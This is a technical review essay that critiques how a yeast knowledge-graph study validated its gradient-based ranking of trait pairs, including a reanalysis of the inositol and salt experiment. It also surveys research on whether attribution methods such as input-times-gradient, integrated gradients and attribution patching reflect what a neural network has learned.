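| | Low inositol | Medium inositol | High inositol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No salt | 97.3 | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| 0.3 molar salt | 87.8 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| 0.6 molar salt | 66.7 | 75.8 | 74.8 |

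The stronger salt dose cut growth by 30.6 at low inositol, but by only 9.7 at medium inositol and 8.0 at high inositol.

Each interaction term in the regression is a four-way difference, with low inositol and no salt as the "neither" case. For medium inositol and 0.6 molar salt, the term is 75.8 - 66.7 - 85.5 + 97.3 = 20.9.

| Combination | Interaction | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium inositol, 0.3 molar salt | 13.1 | 0.165 |
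| High inositol, 0.3 molar salt | 13.4 | 0.164 |
| Medium inositol, 0.6 molar salt | 20.9 | 0.027 |
| High inositol, 0.6 molar salt | 22.6 | 0.021 |

Both terms at the stronger salt dose are significant at the 0.05 threshold, and neither is at the weaker dose. Kronström and colleagues conclude that inositol "rescued" cells from salt stress.

The evidence that inositol's effect depends on salt is stronger than the evidence that inositol rescues growth in salt. The interaction of 20.9 for medium inositol at the stronger salt dose combines a 9.1 gain in growth from adding inositol with salt and an 11.8 loss from adding it without salt. For high inositol, the gain is 8.1 and the loss is 14.6. The losses are odd because the mutant depends on inositol. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 7 for each gain, so neither gain would be significant by itself.

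All four interaction terms also share one reference group, the cells with low inositol and no salt. If those cells grew unusually well by chance, every separate effect of inositol or salt would look more negative and every interaction more positive. The results show this pattern. A joint test of all four terms would have addressed much of this problem, but the article doesn't report one. The usual correction for four separate tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and none of the four p-values is below it.

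The repeats were wells on one plate, which the robot filled from one overnight culture. They measure variation between wells, but not how much the result would vary with a fresh culture on another day. Repeating the experiment with several cultures would be inexpensive and would strengthen the claim more than adding wells.

### How much one confirmed pair shows

Even if the interaction is real, it is weak evidence that the ranking works, because biologists already had reason to expect it. Kronström (2025) writes in his licentiate thesis, *Knowledge Representations for Scientific Discovery*, that the interaction "may not be novel from a biological perspective" and that earlier work on inositol and membranes suggests a mechanism. He counts it as a discovery for the model because the graph didn't state it.

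That is a fair defence against the charge that the model merely looked up the answer. It does little to show that the ranking found the pair for the right reason, since a biologist choosing sensible pairs of nutrients and stresses might have found it too. Kronström adds that the system's hypotheses are not always of high biological interest, and suggests that language models could help rank or refine them.

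The larger problem is that the experiment had no low-ranked pair for comparison. If half of all nutrient and stress pairs would show a significant interaction in this kind of test, even a perfect ranking would only double the chance of success, and one success would be weak evidence that the ranking works. It would be much stronger evidence if only 5% of pairs interacted significantly. We can't tell which situation applies without running the same test on pairs ranked near the bottom.

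The experiment also tested something different from what the algorithm ranked. The ranked pair concerns strains that lack two genes, one with an edge to inositol use and the other with an edge to salt resistance. The experiment instead changed the amounts of two chemicals given to a strain chosen for lacking one gene. All the training data came from a single set of standard growth conditions, so the network was never trained to predict the effect of changing the amount of salt. Its predictions about the double deletions could be right or wrong whether or not the chemicals interact.

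The ranking also did not predict the direction of the effect. The two edges in the chosen pair record that a gene affects inositol use or salt resistance, but not whether it increases or decreases them. Kronström and colleagues would also have counted it as a success if inositol had made salt stress worse, which made their hypothesis easier to confirm than one that specified a direction.

Kronström and colleagues write in their abstract that the experiment "validates" the finding. They are more careful in their discussion, where they call it "only an initial proof of concept" and ask for much more extensive evaluation of the method's reliability. The second description is accurate. The study shows that a product ranking can lead to a feasible experiment with an interesting result, but not how often that would happen or whether another selection method would do as well.

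### What a controlled test would need

A better test would compare perhaps 20 pairs from the top of the list with 20 from the bottom, all having passed the same laboratory filter. The researchers would fix the doses, the mutants and the statistical test in advance, and whoever analysed the growth curves would not know which pairs had ranked highly. If 12 of the top pairs and 4 of the bottom pairs showed an interaction, the difference would be significant (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). At one plate per pair, the test would need 40 plates, which is realistic for a robotic laboratory.

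Even if the top-ranked pairs did better than the bottom-ranked ones, that would not show that multiplying the scores helps. The top pairs contain traits with large individual scores, which may be more likely to affect growth in any experiment. The test should therefore include pairs chosen by simpler rules, such as adding the two scores or counting how many genes have each trait. It should also include pairs ranked by the four-way difference, which is feasible to compute for this network. A ranking from a network with random weights would serve as a randomization test.

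Some of this needs no new laboratory work. The 2016 growth data already contain many strains that lack one gene with an edge to inositol use and another with an edge to salt resistance. Researchers could check whether those strains grow better or worse than expected from their two single deletions, and compare them with strains whose missing genes have low-ranked traits. This would test the algorithm's actual prediction across thousands of trait pairs. For a fair test, they would compute the ranking from one set of genes and check it on another.

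## The case that the scores do not reflect what the model learned

A ranked list of trait pairs is useful only if it reflects something the network learned from the growth data. Critics of gradient-based attributions argue that the scores can depend mainly on other things, such as the sizes of the inputs or the choice of zero point. They made most of these arguments between 2017 and 2022, usually using image classifiers. Only some of the arguments apply to a graph model that predicts growth.

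### Randomizing the weights

Researchers used to judge attributions largely by eye. For an image classifier, the scores form a picture called a saliency map, and a map looked good if it highlighted the object. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that an edge detector produces very similar pictures without using any model. The paper proposed comparing a trained network's map with one from a network of the same design with random weights. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a method that produces the same map for both networks can't show what the trained one learned.

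They randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started with the layer nearest the output and randomized one more layer at a time until they reached the input, recomputing the map at each stage. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomized a single layer and left the others trained. They used Inception v3, which they randomized in 17 blocks, and two smaller networks, one convolutional and one with only fully connected layers. The smaller networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

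They measured the similarity between the original and randomized maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the scores, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated;
- the same correlation after dropping the signs of the scores;
- the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two pictures;
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each part of a picture.

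To calibrate these measures, they compared real saliency maps for 50 images with random noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero, so a high value indicates a real resemblance.

The plain gradient passed the test because its maps changed when the weights did. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues found the same failure in a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, so the problem isn't limited to classifiers.

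Whether input-times-gradient passes the randomization test depends on whether the user keeps the signs of the scores. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognizable after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The rank correlation without signs stayed high, and so did the two image-similarity measures. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated gradients behaved the same way.

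### Training on shuffled labels

The other randomization test randomizes the training labels rather than the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures and trained networks on them to more than 95% accuracy. Because nothing about a picture predicts a shuffled label, the networks had to memorize the answers, and they did no better than chance on new pictures. An attribution that explains how pictures relate to labels should change completely when the labels are shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it explains nothing about diagnosis.

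The input-times-gradient maps changed, mostly in their signs, but the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. They also describe their work as a step toward better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

Later researchers repaired some methods and extended the criticism to others. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes computing input-times-gradient for every possible label, then comparing the scores across labels to decide which pixels to remove. This requires several labels, so it has no direct equivalent for a network that predicts one number. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, accepts that the results were alarming but reports the counterargument that a failure may be specific to one combination of method and task.

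*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites similar failures in much newer methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, which look for meaningful parts inside a network. The title refers to a brain-scan study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, a result that correcting for the number of comparisons would have removed. The paper argues that the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network.

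### Why the input dominates the product

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the picture that remains after the model's weights are randomized to the multiplication by the input, since only the gradient depends on the model. When they multiplied a fixed image by different random vectors instead of the gradient, the image's structure dominated the result, especially when many pixels were zero.

A small example shows how this happens. Take eight inputs, four of them zero, and two unrelated sets of gradients:

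| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradients, network A | 0.5 | -0.8 | 0.6 | -0.9 | 1.1 | -0.3 | 0.7 | -0.4 |
| Gradients, network B | 0.7 | 0.5 | -0.9 | -0.6 | -0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | -1.1 |
| Scores, network A | 4.0 | -4.8 | 2.4 | -1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores, network B | 5.6 | 3.0 | -3.6 | -1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

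The absolute values of the two networks' gradients have a rank correlation of 0.05. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs raises this correlation to 0.92, even though the networks have nothing in common. When the signs are kept, the correlation of the scores is only 0.03. Adebayo and colleagues also found a high correlation without signs and a low one with them.

Multiplying pairs of scores strengthens this effect. Only 6 of the 28 possible pairs in the example have a nonzero product, and they are the same 6 for any network. The product also includes the values of both inputs, so when both are large, each one increases the size of the product.

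The sign of a product of two scores is weaker evidence of what a model learned than the sign of a single score. If one model predicted fitness and another output the exact negative of those predictions, every single score would have the opposite sign in the second model, but every product would be the same. A reader therefore can't tell from the products alone whether a model predicts fitness or its opposite.

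This argument applies directly if the scores are for coordinates of node embeddings, because those inputs vary in size. The scores in the yeast study seem more likely to be for edges. In that case every input is 1, so no edge scores higher because of its input value.

The graph itself can still dominate the scores. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a single convolutional layer with random weights produces maps that look like edge detection, because of how the layer connects neighbouring pixels. A graph network with random weights also builds a pattern into its scores. In the yeast network, facts more than two steps from a gene still score zero, and only the largest neighbour value in each position gets a gradient. A fact compared with few others will have the largest value in more positions, whatever the network has learned.

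Adding up products over strains tends to push common pairs to both ends of the list, even if a network has learned nothing. Suppose its products are independent random numbers of typical size s, as often positive as negative. The total for a pair of facts that occurs in 10,000 strains will typically be about 100 × s from zero, and the total for a pair that occurs in 100 strains will be about 10 × s from zero.

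### Moving the zero point

Input-times-gradient measures every input from zero, but often the position of zero is a matter of convention. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that make identical predictions and get different scores. The first layer of a network computes w·x + b, where w holds the weights and b is the bias. Add a constant m to every input, and subtract w·m from the bias:

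w·(x + m) + (b - w·m) = w·x + b

The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, so the predictions and gradients don't change, but the score of input i changes from x_i times the gradient to (x_i + m_i) times the same gradient.

Kindermans and colleagues compared two digit classifiers. One took pixels coded from 0 to 1, and the other took the same pixels coded from -1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. Their plain gradient maps were identical, but their input-times-gradient maps differed. Their integrated gradients maps also differed when the baseline was zero, but not when it was a black image, because the value for black shifted along with the other pixel values.

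They then chose the shift to produce a particular picture. A score of s with a gradient of g requires a shifted input of s/g, so the shift is s/g - x. Using a hand-drawn cat as the target, they produced an explanation of a digit that showed a cat. They had to limit the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. Anyone would notice a cat, but they point out that nobody could catch such an error by eye in a language or audio model. A list of yeast traits would be just as hard to check.

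Shifting an input's zero point can also reorder a list of pairs. Suppose a model predicts 2a + b + c, so none of its inputs interact, and a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2.5. The scores are 2, 3 and 2.5, so the pair with the largest product is b and c. If a is instead recorded on a scale whose zero is 5 units lower, the same case has a = 6, and the same model is 2a + b + c - 10. The scores become 12, 3 and 2.5, and the pair b and c drops from first place to last.

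The argument is weak for scores on inputs where zero has a meaning. In a one-hot feature, zero means that the category is absent. In PyTorch Geometric's list of ones for edges, it means that no message passes.

This argument has much more force for learned embeddings. Summing a score over the embedding's coordinates protects it against rotation of the embedding, but a shift can still change it. Adding the same vector c to the starting embedding of every node in a GraphSAGE network raises both the average and the coordinate-wise maximum of a node's neighbours by exactly c. The first layer's bias can absorb this change and the change in the node's own embedding, so the predictions stay the same. But each node's summed score changes by the dot product of c and that node's gradient. Because gradients differ between nodes, the order of their scores can change.

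The bias can't always cancel the shift exactly. If a network adds up a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, the change caused by the shift depends on how many neighbours the node has. In a knowledge graph with separate weights for each edge type, it depends on which types of edge the node has. These networks partly constrain where the origin is, but they don't give it a meaning. The boxes in the yeast study don't give it a meaning either, because whether one box lies inside another depends only on their relative positions.

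Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalizing the data before computing attributions, for example by subtracting the average. This removes the effect of a constant shift and makes zero represent the average node. They caution that other transformations could still cause problems.

### Changing the gradients but not the predictions

Most classifiers compute a number called a logit for each class and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of the added function, which can be anything.

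For example, suppose the logits of two classes are 2a and b. The gradient of the first logit is 2 for a and 0 for b. Adding 5b - 2a to both logits gives 5b and 6b - 2a. Their difference is still 2a - b, so the classifier is the same. But the gradient of the first logit is now 0 for a and 5 for b, so all the credit has moved from a to b.

This argument doesn't apply to a regression model such as the yeast network. Its only output is the prediction, so adding a function to that output changes the prediction. For the same reason, the argument doesn't apply to a yes-or-no classifier with a single sigmoid output. Even in a softmax classifier, the user can avoid the problem by differentiating the probability instead of the logit.

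An argument in Srinivas and Fleuret's appendix does carry over to regression models. Adding a small, high-frequency sine wave, ε·sin(mx), changes a model's output by at most ε but can change its gradient by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the output changes by at most 0.001, while the gradient can change by 10. Two regression models could therefore make almost identical predictions and have completely different scores. This proves that accurate predictions don't guarantee meaningful gradients, though not that ordinary training produces such oscillations. One can check for them by averaging the gradient over slightly different inputs.

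Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why classifier gradients look sensible if they can vary so freely. They suspected that the logits encode a rough model of what images in each class look like. In their experiments, the gradients became better at identifying unimportant pixels when training improved this hidden model, and worse when training damaged it. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. The yeast network predicts a growth rate, not a logit, so this explanation doesn't apply to it either.

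### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved the most general result against attributions. They consider someone who uses a score to answer a simple question about the model near one input, such as whether the prediction will rise or fall if feature j increases a little. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

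- A complete method gives scores that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction on the baseline.
- A linear method, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem also requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the family of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

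Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores beats random guessing in the worst case. If a rule decides between "rising" and "falling", its lowest probability of being right about a rising model and its lowest probability of being right about a falling model add up to at most 1, the same total a coin flip gives.

The proof works by bending the model far away from the input. Here are two functions of one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3:

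- A(x) falls from 0 to -1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then rises with slope 1.
- B(x) rises from 0 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls with slope 1.

A and B both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x raises A and lowers B. Input-times-gradient, the simpler method, gives 3 for A and -3 for B, which correctly shows the direction of each change in this example.

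The theorem doesn't cover input-times-gradient because the method, though linear, is not complete. The exception is a ReLU network without biases, where the scores do add up to the output. But such a network doesn't meet the theorem's richness condition. Multiplying all its inputs by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the output can't bend between the baseline and the input as the proof requires.

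| Method | Linear | Complete | Covered by the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | yes | no | no |
| Input-times-gradient | yes | only for ReLU networks without biases | no |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes |
| SHAP (based on Shapley values) | yes | yes | yes |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is enough to answer questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly. The same is true of input-times-gradient for any single nonzero input, since dividing the score by the input recovers the gradient. But once the user sums the scores of many coordinates, the separate gradients can't be recovered.

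A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution scores could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but on images it was no better than the other methods. They didn't test input-times-gradient, which contains no more information about the model than the gradient does.

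The theorem is only slightly relevant to the yeast list, because it concerns small changes near an input, while the four-way difference concerns removing facts altogether. Removing an edge changes its value from 1 to 0, which is the baseline. A neighbourhood wide enough to include removal therefore includes the baseline, so the theorem's first condition fails. The theorem would matter if someone replaced input-times-gradient with integrated gradients to fix saturation and used the new scores to predict the effect of a small change.

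*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when one group of features is correlated, separate scores for each feature can't describe even some very simple functions, but scores for groups of features can.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and recomputing the prediction many times. In their example, about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect more than 90% of models that are sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms. That many predictions would take a long time with a slow model but very little time with the small final network in the yeast study.

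### Small changes to the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that attributions can change drastically when the input barely does. They moved every pixel of 512 photographs up or down at random by 8 units (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255). The classifier gave the same answers, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed among the top 1,000. This held for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disrupt the scores altered them more. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) also found gradient maps very vulnerable to designed changes, though training the network on such changes made the maps much more robust.

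Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the attribution method, because the gradient really does differ between the two inputs and the method reports it correctly. This distinction does little to help someone who is using the scores to choose an experiment. They also expect fragility to grow with the number of input features, because many tiny effects add up.

A fact in a knowledge graph can't be changed by 3%. The nearest equivalent is a database with some facts missing, so a fair check would delete a random 1% of the facts, recompute the list and count how many of the top pairs remain.

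### A randomization test for a list of pairs

The critics' arguments lead to a practical test of any ranked list of pairs, including the yeast list. The researcher computes the list again from networks that can't have learned the relevant facts, and checks whether it changes:

1. Compute the list from several properly trained networks, using the same sample of strains for each.
2. Give networks of the same design random weights, and compute a list from each in exactly the same way.
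3. Train networks on shuffled growth data, and compute their lists too.
4. Compare the lists by rank correlation and by the number of pairs they share near the top.

Agreement between two trained networks is the standard for judging agreement between a trained network and a random one. Suppose two trained networks share 60 of their top 100 pairs. If a trained network and a random one share 55, almost all of that agreement comes from the graph and the arithmetic, but if they share only 5, training has influenced the list. Comparing the trained list with pure chance would make nearly any list look impressive, because with millions of possible pairs, two unrelated lists would share almost none of their top 100. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns about this mistake.

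The comparison must use the product scores in the form that produced the original list, with or without signs, since Adebayo and colleagues got opposite results from the two. It should also include runs with the original starting boxes and with random ones, to show how much of the list comes from the hierarchy of categories. The original boxes already encode that hierarchy, so a network that keeps them still contains some biological information even when its weights are random.

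Adebayo and colleagues could make their networks memorize shuffled labels, but a network of this size probably can't memorize 10 million shuffled growth measurements. It would learn to predict the average for every strain, and its scores would be close to zero. A better method is to shuffle the gene names, so that each gene gets another gene's whole growth record. Some genes would still be much more harmful to lose than others, so the network would have something to learn, but the facts in the graph would no longer belong to the right genes.

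The same procedure gives a p-value for a single pair, such as inositol use and salt resistance. The researcher counts the random networks in which the pair ranks at least as high as in the trained network, adds 1, and divides by the number of random networks plus 1. Ranks work better than totals because random weights can change the size of every score. With 199 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, just low enough to meet the usual correction for testing all ten published pairs. Random networks need no training, and scoring them on a sample of perhaps 100,000 strains would keep the computation manageable.

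Another version would test whether the list depends on interactions in the growth data. The researcher would replace each strain's fitness with the value expected if the effects of its two deletions added up, retrain the network and compute the list again. If inositol and salt kept their places, the measured interactions between genes could not explain their rank.

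## The case that the tests overstate the problem

Defenders of gradient scores agree that an explanation of a network should change when the network's weights do, but they object to how Adebayo and colleagues tested for this. Some attribute the results to the multiplication by the input and the way the pictures were made, others to the choice of images, and others to the test procedure. For a ranked list of pairs, the most useful defence is that a rough score is good enough if someone then checks each candidate directly.

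### Signs, shared zeros and the input multiplier

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied within months in *A Note about* (2018). They re-examined an early workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The workshop paper had reported that integrated gradients scores for a digit classifier kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 with the original scores as the weights became random.

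Sundararajan and Taly traced this to two choices in the analysis. It ignored signs, and it included the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero in every network. Shared zeros are enough to produce a high correlation: two random lists of positive numbers with zeros in the same half of their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 images:

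| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomization |
| --- | --- |
| All pixels, signs dropped | nearly 1 |
| Nonzero pixels only, signs dropped | about 0.4 |
| All pixels, signs kept | 0 |

The correlation of about 0.4 comes from the image. Multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors and dropping the signs gave results with an average correlation of 0.424. The full-length paper by Adebayo and colleagues addresses these concerns and reports correlations both with and without signs.

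Shared zeros distort comparisons of pair scores more than comparisons of single scores. If 80% of the inputs are zero, 96% of the pairs have a product of zero in every network. Anyone comparing two lists of product scores should leave those pairs out. Among the remaining pairs, the inputs account for the same share of the variation as they do in single scores, because on a logarithmic scale, multiplying two scores doubles both the variation due to the inputs and the variation due to the gradients.

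In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Captum developers Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input, which Captum calls global and local attribution, respectively. They randomized an Inception image classifier layer by layer, starting from the output. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third layer onward, and their structural similarity to the original map was about half as high as with it. The rank correlation fell to about zero in both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized.

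The multiplier mattered much less for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to tell positive from negative sentences, and then randomized its layers. Scores from before and after randomization had a typical cosine similarity near zero, with or without the multiplier. The researchers suggest two reasons: unlike a photograph, a word's embedding has no visible outline, and summing a word's scores over the embedding's coordinates lets positive and negative values cancel. Node embeddings in a graph model resemble word embeddings in both respects, so a user who sums over coordinates may avoid the problem seen in images.

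These results mostly support the plain gradient. Kokhlikyan and colleagues accept that the input multiplier is why global integrated gradients fail on images, and they extend this explanation to Captum's InputXGradient. They advise users to compare scores with and without the multiplier. But someone who always drops it can measure only how the prediction would respond to a small change in each input, not how much each input contributed.

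The complaint about the multiplier never applied to edge scores, so if the yeast scores are edge scores, rebutting it doesn't make them more credible.

### Pictures with only one object

A digit image contains nothing but a digit, so a good map of a trained classifier should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similarity between the two networks' maps on such images is not evidence about the attribution method. They suspect the same is true of photographs with one centred object. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images researchers test it on.

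They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image decides the answer:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say which ones were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from one set of five classes, which included espresso, and never from the other set. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

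Yona and Greenfeld tested the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation. Both methods produced maps for trained networks that differed from those for random networks, and in the tasks with two objects, both highlighted the object that determined the label. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original test, so whether a method passes can depend on the task.

The comparison between the digit network and the shape network is especially good evidence, because both were trained and their maps highlighted different objects in the same image. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from a few examples and didn't test input-times-gradient. It would probably pass too, since multiplying by the pixels can't highlight an object whose gradients are near zero.

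A method's failure on one task still matters if it passes on a designed task, though. If a method gives the same map for a trained digit classifier and a random one, the map may well be correct, but the user can't tell from it what training contributed.

The yeast graph is more like the crowded images than the single digits. Each gene has many facts attached to it, and probably only some of them affect growth, so the high-scoring facts should differ between a trained network and a random one. A randomization test would therefore be fairer on this graph, and failing it would be stronger evidence against the scores.

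### What the test rewards

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a disagreement between occlusion and randomization tests. In the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how fast the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the gradient, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients. In the randomization test, the gradient methods had done better than Guided Backpropagation.

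Binder and colleagues found two explanations. The first is that noisy methods score well on the test. The structural similarity between two maps is close to zero if either is random noise, so a noisy method looks very sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise, and multiplying them by the input doesn't remove the noise.

The other is that randomizing layers from the output down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the trained lower layers filter out the grass in a photograph, random upper layers can't respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two equal-sized groups of activations, with those in one group at least 10 times as strong as those in the other. By Binder and colleagues'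 theorem, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching the stronger group's contribution.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its output scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. Since the prediction stayed similar, the explanation should too. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a method's attribution scores, but can't rank the methods that pass.

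This is a poor defence of input-times-gradient, because it supports the methods that did badly in the randomization test and raises the possibility that input-times-gradient looked sensitive partly because it is noisy. The occlusion test is also imperfect, since it feeds the network unusual images, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. One was a smooth version that averages the scores over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing networks. The gradient methods did worse once the averaging removed some of their noise. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

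Their efficient version measures how complex a map is, using the entropy of a histogram of its scores, and checks whether that complexity rises when all the weights are random, rather than comparing the maps themselves. Using this version changed the ranking a good deal and put Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, including input-times-gradient. The scores of all ten changed at least somewhat when the weights changed, so every method passes a test that only requires some effect. But all ten did poorly in absolute terms, and none was consistently the best. They also found problems with the tests themselves, rating the reliability of each version of the test between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether it ignored small disturbances and reacted to large ones.

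A randomization test for a list of pairs can avoid both faults by randomizing every weight, so that no trained layers remain, and by comparing two trained networks to reveal noise.

### Making the classes compete

Another response is to change the score so that it passes the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* compares the classes' input-times-gradient scores at each pixel. A pixel keeps a positive score for the predicted class only if no other class gives it a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. The method sets all other scores to zero. On VGG-19, a large image classifier, the map went almost blank when any layer had random weights, while ordinary input-times-gradient still showed the bird in the image.

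The blank map follows from simple probability. With k classes and random gradients, each class is equally likely to win a pixel, so a pixel's score becomes zero with probability 1 - 1/k, which is 90% for 10 classes and 99.9% for 1,000. In a trained network, the predicted class has a much larger output than the others, so it keeps more of its pixels.

With a single numerical output, like the yeast network's, k is 1 and the probability is 0. The scores have nothing to compete with, so the method reduces to ordinary input-times-gradient. Treating "high growth" and "low growth" as two classes wouldn't help if one output is the negative of the other, because a score of 2 for one class would be -2 for the other and every score would survive. A network that predicted growth under several conditions would provide competing scores, but a fact that harmed growth under every condition would keep its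 score for only one.

### Screening first, then intervening

Researchers who study language models often use a gradient score only to choose what to measure. They want to know which internal components, such as attention heads (which move information between words), cause a behaviour. The direct method, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt, runs the rest of the model, and measures the change in the output.

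Activation patching requires a separate run for every component and prompt, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains. For 1,000 components and 100 prompts, that makes 100,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each replacement by multiplying the difference between the replacement and original activations by the gradient. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, or 300 passes in this example. If the replacement activation is zero, the estimate is the input-times-gradient score for an internal component, with the sign reversed.

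Researchers can measure how good attribution patching's estimates are by comparing them with activation patching, which provides the right answers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports Kendall rank correlations between the two methods from 0.35 to 0.72, depending on the model and task. At 0.35, attribution patching puts two randomly chosen components in the right order about 68% of the time, and at 0.72 about 86% of the time.

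Some failures are much worse. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested models on sentences about two people, where the model has to name the one who receives an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching scores had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, so they were useless there. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports that, in preliminary work on balancing parentheses, approximations of this kind didn't find the parts of a model that account for its behaviour, and its experiments use activation patching instead.

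A screen can also miss an important component. In the smaller GPT-2, on the same kind of sentence, Zhang and Wang found an attention head with the 7th-largest measured effect that attribution patching ranked 27th. Anyone who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. False alarms lead to some extra measurements, but nobody goes back to check the components the screen rejected.

Several fixes keep most of the speed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the ordinary gradient with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which treat attention weights and some other parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. This raised the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 with the same amount of compute. Another variant averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does.

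Zhang and Wang add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes. For x² at x = 3, it corrects the estimate from 18 to the exact value, 9. The table gives the average error before and after a five-step version of this correction. The error is measured on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected |
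| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the recipient | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 56.9% |

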